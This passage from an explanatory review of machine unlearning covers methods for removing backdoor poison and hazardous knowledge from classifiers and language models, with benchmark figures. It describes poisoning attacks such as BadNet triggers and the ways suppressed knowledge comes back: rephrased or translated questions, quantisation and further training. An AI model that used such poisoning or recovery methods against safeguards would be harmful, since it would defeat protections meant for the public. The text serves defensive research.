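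With the same settings, Potion also removed 97.28% of the BadNet poison from a Vision Transformer trained on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Removal fell to 80.78% when the trigger was a faint wave pattern spread over the whole image. On the full thousand-class ImageNet, Potion removed 70.83% of the BadNet poison. It could sometimes work from a single known example, removing 68.01% on the CIFAR collections, but failed completely when the trigger appeared in a different corner each time. If the owner knows all the poison, retraining is more thorough. It removed 99.99% on the CIFAR collections, compared with 94.50% for Potion, and a trigger that still works in a few per cent of cases could be serious in a car.

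### Poison without a shared pattern

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) reach a much more negative conclusion in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. They tested eight methods, including SSD. Although they gave every method the complete list of poisoned examples, none removed all the kinds of poison they tried, even with up to a tenth of the computation used for the original training.

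The difference probably lies in the attacks. BadNet puts the same patch on every poisoned image. Pawelczyk and colleagues used a targeted attack that subtly changes training images, but not their labels, so that the network misclassifies one particular test image. They also introduced a Gaussian attack, which adds different random noise to each poisoned image. It does not noticeably reduce accuracy, but it allows a sensitive test for traces of the data. The tester records the noise and calculates which small changes to the clean image would most increase the network's loss. These changes are correlated with the recorded noise if the network trained on the noisy image, but not otherwise.

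Pawelczyk and colleagues tried SSD at a range of settings, up to the point where the network's accuracy began to fall, and the test still detected a significant part of the forget set. They attribute the conflict with the earlier results to their more adversarial attacks. Another possible reason is that a shared patch gives SSD a small group of parameters to shrink, while hundreds of unrelated noise patterns may not.

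One of their explanations for the failures applies less to SSD. In experiments with simple linear models, poisoning moved the parameters in a direction almost at right angles to the updates from clean data, so more training on clean data could not undo it. SSD uses the poisoned examples themselves to select parameters, rather than relying on clean training. Their tests of SSD were also limited to image classifiers and did not include the attack that lowers overall accuracy. Before any unlearning, the targeted attack already failed on about 70% of the test images they chose.

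The two sets of results are compatible, because Potion works well against a visible patch but has not been tested against the attacks on which SSD failed here. The Gaussian result matters most for privacy, since that noise causes no faulty behaviour to correct. The targeted attack is the greater security concern. *MUBox* (2025), a separate evaluation of unlearning methods, also found that how well they removed poison varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings.

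### Moving the corruption into spare neurons

Schoepf and Brintrup examined the role of shared patterns more directly with researchers at Google in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer et al., 2025). They classify tasks by how much of the corrupted data the owner has found and by how regular the corruption is. Random wrong labels have low regularity because the affected images have nothing in common. Swapping the labels of two classes has medium regularity, and a poison trigger has high regularity.

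Potion does badly at removing random errors. These errors don't share a small group of parameters, so its search probably keeps shrinking more of the network until accuracy on the known errors drops. ASSD sets in advance how many parameters to shrink, which may be why it did much less damage when removing random errors from delivery records.

REM deals with hidden corruption by giving it somewhere else to go:

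1. It adds new, randomly initialised neurons to the trained network.
2. It trains the original part to forget the known bad examples, without using any other data.
3. It repairs the network by training on all the data, including the corrupted examples. Every example passes through the whole original part and through a random selection of the new neurons. The known bad examples all share one selection. Meanwhile, REM keeps pushing their wrong labels out of the original part.
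4. After repeating the removal and repair for several rounds, it discards the new neurons.

The shared selection gives the network an easy place to store the corruption, so discarding the new neurons should also remove the effect of corrupted examples that were not identified. In a test with half the triggered images known, the original part of the network at first gave the attacker's label for 99% of the poisoned images. After five rounds, this fell to about 10%, which is chance level with ten classes.

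The main comparison used a small ResNet9 trained on CIFAR10 with 1,000 corrupted images. The results are averages over all three kinds of corruption and ten discovery rates, from 10% to 100%. The combined score multiplies the other two measures in each run before averaging:

| Method | Corrupted images given their true label | Clean test accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.33% | 89.94% | 31.72 |
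| Potion | 49.39% | 53.06% | 36.16 |
| Retraining without the known bad data | 53.61% | 90.46% | 48.52 |
| REM | 81.16% | 90.54% | 73.40 |

REM also scored 73.27 with a Vision Transformer trained on photographs of house numbers, where retraining scored 56.36. Potion's low average comes from tasks it was not designed for, and the *Potion* paper had already excluded wrong labels without a trigger. But an owner who doesn't know what kind of corruption is present can't tell in advance whether Potion is safe to use, and a wrong guess can badly damage the model, as when clean accuracy dropped to 53.06%.

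Redirection accounts for less of REM's advantage than its name implies. When Schoepf and colleagues replaced it with ordinary training on the data left after removing the known bad examples, the combined score fell only from 73.40 to 69.82. The removal step alone scored 56.40. Because the combined score averages very different tasks, it could hide a larger benefit for triggers, where retraining on hidden poison does the most harm. REM also lacks much of what made SSD attractive, because the owner must keep the full training data, with labels, and train the network again for several rounds.

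## Whether these methods can remove capabilities from language models

Brintrup and her co-authors developed their unlearning methods for classifiers, to handle deletion requests, incorrect records and poisoned data. They do not claim that SSD could make a language model unable to help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Other researchers have tested SSD for removing such capabilities, and it performed badly.

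Capability removal starts from something the model can do rather than from particular training examples. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) defines the forget set as texts that demonstrate the unwanted ability, whether or not they come from the training data. *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* (Tan and Gong, 2025) points out that the request may come from a regulator or a corporate customer with no access to that data. In that case there is usually no retain set, and no retrained model to compare with.

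For image classifiers, the closest equivalent to removing a capability is forgetting a whole class. An owner who removes the rocket class wants the network to fail on every rocket, including those in photographs it never trained on, and knows in advance what the score should be. The same is true of removing a dangerous skill from a language model, where scores on a multiple-choice test should fall to the level of guessing.

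Unlike the rockets in a dataset, which share a class label, the documents that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous have no label that identifies them all. Much of that text also teaches ordinary biology. SSD's selection rule adds another difficulty because it is designed to spare the parameters behind widely used knowledge, and a dangerous ability depends heavily on such knowledge, including general chemistry, programming and English.

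The retrained model is also the wrong standard for removing capabilities. For a deletion request, it is fine if a retrained classifier still recognises most seascapes from what it knows of other landscapes. But if the forgotten subject were nerve agents, a model that could work out most of the answers from ordinary chemistry would still be dangerous. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that a language model may rebuild a forgotten synthesis route from harmless knowledge it kept. They consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, because it concerns specific, identifiable data, and they also see promise in removing the effects of poisoned data. Brintrup's group works on both uses.

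Even in a very simple model, it is hard to remove a combination while keeping its parts. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, trained a model on every pairing of a set of colours with a set of shapes, then tried to remove one pair, such as the red circle, while keeping all the others. They tested 20 unlearning methods, including SSD, and only retraining from scratch worked for every pair.

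### The test on hazardous knowledge

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested SSD directly on a language model in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The March 2024 version of the benchmark, whose name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous information or a step towards it, because publishing the dangerous information itself would help attackers. Random guessing would score about 25%.

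The researchers tried to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The forget set consisted of biology papers and passages about hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub. A language model has no class labels, so they based SSD's importance measure on how badly the model predicts the words of a text. They compared the forget set with a retain set of Wikipedia articles rather than with the model's full training data. They searched over six selection thresholds and six shrinking strengths.

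Their own method trains the model to process hazardous text differently while leaving its processing of harmless text alone. It reduces

loss = ‖h(x_f) − (h₀(x_f) + c·v)‖² + w·‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h(x) is the list of numbers that one inner layer produces for text x, and h₀(x) is the same list in the original model. The first term pushes the layer's response to hazardous text x_f a distance c in the direction v. The second term, weighted by w, keeps its response to harmless text x_r close to the original model's. In the March 2024 version, called CUT, v is the difference between the layer's responses to "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a hazardous subject. Later work calls the method RMU, which Lee and colleagues describe as pushing in a random direction instead.

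| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) | Conversation (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 7.33 |
| After SSD | 55.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% | 5.48 |
| After CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 7.20 |

MMLU is a broad exam, also with four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. SSD removed about a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing in hazardous biology and half of it in cybersecurity, but also half of its advantage in general knowledge. CUT removed nearly all of the advantage in biology and cybersecurity, and less than 5% of it in general knowledge. SSD was damaging the model in general more than removing a subject, and it also cut the score on hazardous chemistry, which nobody was trying to remove, from 44.2% to 35.9%.

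CUT was not precise either. Accuracy on MMLU's virology questions, which cover knowledge that a medical student needs, fell from 52.4% to 22.9%.

Li and colleagues were comparing SSD with their own method, and some of the damage may come from how they adapted SSD. Wikipedia articles contain little conversation, so using them as the harmless text did little to protect the parameters that conversation needs. But if the low thresholds they tried were worth trying, few parameters can have been specific to the hazardous material, which is a more basic problem. Foster and colleagues set the threshold, α, between 5 and 50 for images. Li and colleagues, after some exploration by hand, searched between 0.1 and 5. At 0.1, SSD can shrink a parameter that matters only a tenth as much to the hazardous text as to the harmless text.

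Other methods have improved on RMU since these 2024 results. On the same Zephyr-7B, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower scores than RMU on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, with slightly better general knowledge. A low WMDP score is limited evidence of safety, because the questions test whether a model can pick out a fact, not whether it can guide someone through an attack.

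### Later methods that compare importance

SSD's central idea, comparing what matters to the unwanted data with what matters to everything else, has appeared in methods for newer kinds of model. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *RAZOR*, apply a version of it to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. RAZOR scores whole layers and attention heads, which are components that relate parts of an input to one another, rather than single parameters:

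score = (‖g_f‖ / ‖θ‖) × (1 − cos(g_f, g_r))^α

Here θ is the component's parameters, and the gradients g_f and g_r describe how changing them would affect the losses on the forget set and the retain set. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is unrelated to SSD's threshold. If ‖g_f‖ is 2, ‖θ‖ is 10 and α is 1, the score is 0.2 when the gradients are at right angles. It is zero when they coincide, because any change that raised the loss on the forget set would raise the loss on the retain set equally. SSD can't distinguish these cases because it squares each derivative, which discards its sign.

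RAZOR also replaces shrinking with small training steps. It changes the highest-scoring components, checks whether the model has forgotten enough, and extends the changes one layer at a time if it hasn't. This takes more work than SSD and requires retained examples for every request, but preserves far more of the model. When Ranjan and colleagues removed a concept from CLIP and tested it on CIFAR10, accuracy on the forget set was similar after SSD (52.0%) and RAZOR (52.5%), but accuracy on the retain set was 25% after SSD and 89% after RAZOR. Their statement that earlier methods select parameters using the forget set alone is wrong about SSD.

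They also used RAZOR to make LLaVA, a chatbot that can interpret images, stop recognising ten celebrities. Its accuracy on them fell from 97.25% to an average of 2.2%, while its scores on two of three general tests barely changed. But RAZOR edits the part of LLaVA that processes images, so although the chatbot can no longer recognise Taylor Swift's face, its language model presumably still has whatever it learned about her from text.

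*Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) works on the language model itself. Task arithmetic subtracts the parameter changes associated with an unwanted task. This version scales the subtraction for each parameter by roughly |g_f| / (|g_f| + |g_r|). A parameter with a gradient of 3 on the forget set (g_f) and 1 on the retain set (g_r) gets three quarters of the full subtraction. The method has no threshold, so it avoids SSD's abrupt cut-off. It still depends on the unwanted knowledge affecting some parameters much more than others.

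### Hidden or removed

A language model may stop giving an answer it could still produce in other circumstances. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, give the example of the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, who was born in Rantzau. Some methods train a model on false claims about a person until the true facts no longer come up. Such a model might answer "Berlin" when asked where Wattenbach was born, yet still say yes when asked whether he was born in Rantzau. Sun and colleagues call this obfuscation. By their definition, a model has unlearned a fact only if it is as uncertain about the answer as a model that never trained on that fact.

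Their alternative trains the model to give equal probability to every option in multiple-choice questions about the person to be forgotten. On open questions about such people, the trained model declined to answer 92.72% of the time. This is better than inventing a birthplace, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because a model can learn to avoid answering questions about information it still contains.

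Rephrasing a question can often expose hidden knowledge. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small Llama model forget 25 facts about the Challenger space shuttle disaster. They then asked about each fact directly, in reverse and indirectly, with many wordings of each, and counted a fact as known if the model revealed it in response to any wording. After unlearning with RMU, the model revealed 4% of the facts when asked directly, 80% when indirect questions were included, and 100% when all question types were included. RMU had taught the model to avoid certain questions without removing any of the facts.

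Counting unlearning as failed if even one of dozens of wordings reveals a fact is strict, but reasonable for dangerous knowledge, since an attacker can keep asking. The test used harmless historical facts and a model with only 3 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to weapons knowledge in a large model. However, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure on WMDP's biology questions in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*. A model trained with NPO, another common method, answered a question with nonsense in English but revealed the same knowledge in Spanish.

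Knowledge can also return when someone changes the model. Li and colleagues found that further training on cybersecurity text restored the hazardous knowledge that CUT had suppressed. Storing a model's parameters with less precision, as companies often do to save memory, is a milder change that involves no training. When Ranjan and colleagues did this to CLIP after SSD, accuracy on the forget set rose from 52.0% to 62.5% on CIFAR10, and from 42.0% to 54.4% on a large collection of web images. When they used RAZOR instead of SSD, it rose by half a percentage point or less.

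Lee and colleagues' experiment is the most damaging for unlearning in general, because it tested the method under ideal conditions. They trained small language models on English and Korean, and another on English alone to represent the ideal result of forgetting Korean. They then trained a bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two were almost indistinguishable. By the standard used for SSD, this is nearly perfect unlearning. Yet when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. They found the same with multiplication and division. Matching a retrained model's outputs is therefore not enough to remove a capability if someone else can train the model further.

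Matching the retrained model's loss also doesn't guarantee matching its outputs. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) show in *Loss is Not Behavior* that methods tuned to the same loss on the forget set can behave very differently from one another and from the retrained model.

### Methods that hold up better

Lee and colleagues' remedy was distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. They first suppressed the unwanted ability with an existing method, then trained a new model with random parameters to imitate the suppressed one. The new model learned the suppressed model's behavior without the unwanted ability that model still contained, and it relearned that ability much more slowly than the suppressed model did. In some cases it was about as slow as a model that had never trained on the material.

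Starting from random parameters costs nearly as much as retraining. Their cheaper version, UNDO, damages the suppressed model instead of replacing it:

1. Suppress the ability with an existing unlearning method.
2. Shrink every parameter and add random noise. At a mixing level of 0.6, for example, each parameter keeps 40% of its value.
3. Train the damaged model to imitate the suppressed one until its general performance recovers.

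At its strongest setting, UNDO produced models that resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computation that retraining took. It required labels for only 0.01% of the training data. These figures come from small models with artificial tasks, although UNDO also made unlearning more robust on the WMDP benchmark. For a frontier model, even 60% of the original training would still be very expensive. But developers already distil large models into cheaper ones, and they could suppress an ability first.

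Unlike UNDO, SSD changes as few parameters as it can and makes no repairs. SSD could in principle provide UNDO's first step, but Lee and colleagues used other methods. They found that the result can depend on how well the first step separates wanted from unwanted abilities. Judging by its scores on WMDP, SSD would probably be a poor choice.

Better training examples help too. Peleg and colleagues wrote direct and reverse questions about each fact, along with questions on closely related subjects that the model should still answer. With these examples, the share of facts left after unlearning with NPO fell from 96% to 12%. The share stayed at 100% with RMU and fell to zero with their own method, JensUn++. After JensUn++, the model's accuracy on the questions it should still answer was 50.5%, compared with 51.1% for the original model. The tests show that JensUn++ resists rephrased questions,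 but they did not include further training, so whether it resists relearning is untested here.

Li and colleagues had in mind a company that keeps its model's parameters private, which weakens the threat because outsiders can't retrain the model without permission. An automated search for prompts that would defeat CUT found none in 2,500 steps, but it succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50. However, the researchers tried only one prompt from each of two subjects, and Peleg and colleagues' indirect questions need no special access to the model.

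*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) compared eleven unlearning methods on removing facts about fictional authors. It tested whether each method removed the facts, preserved the model's other abilities, hid which data had been removed, and let the provider show the removal. No method passed all four tests, and RMU failed to preserve other abilities or hide what it had removed.

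### Leaving the material out of training

A developer can also remove dangerous material before training. Lee and colleagues treat a model trained on perfectly filtered data as the ideal, because it has no hidden knowledge to recover. But they consider such filtering impractical for large language models, since someone has to examine all the training data.

Filtering can't permanently protect a model that other people can train further. Li and colleagues point out that these people can add the hazardous knowledge themselves, although Lee and colleagues found that this takes longer than restoring knowledge that had only been suppressed.

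A filtered model also keeps its general skills. A model trained without any cyberattack material would still learn to program, and might work out some attacks from that. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that a model may rebuild cybersecurity abilities after unlearning. Even perfect data removal would have this limit, because it aims for the same result as filtering.

Unlearning may suit biology better than cybersecurity. Li and colleagues argue that a model's knowledge of historical bioweapons programmes can be removed with little harm to medicine, whereas most cybersecurity knowledge is useful to defenders as well as attackers. For knowledge with both uses, they propose giving the public a model from which it has been removed and letting vetted researchers use the original.
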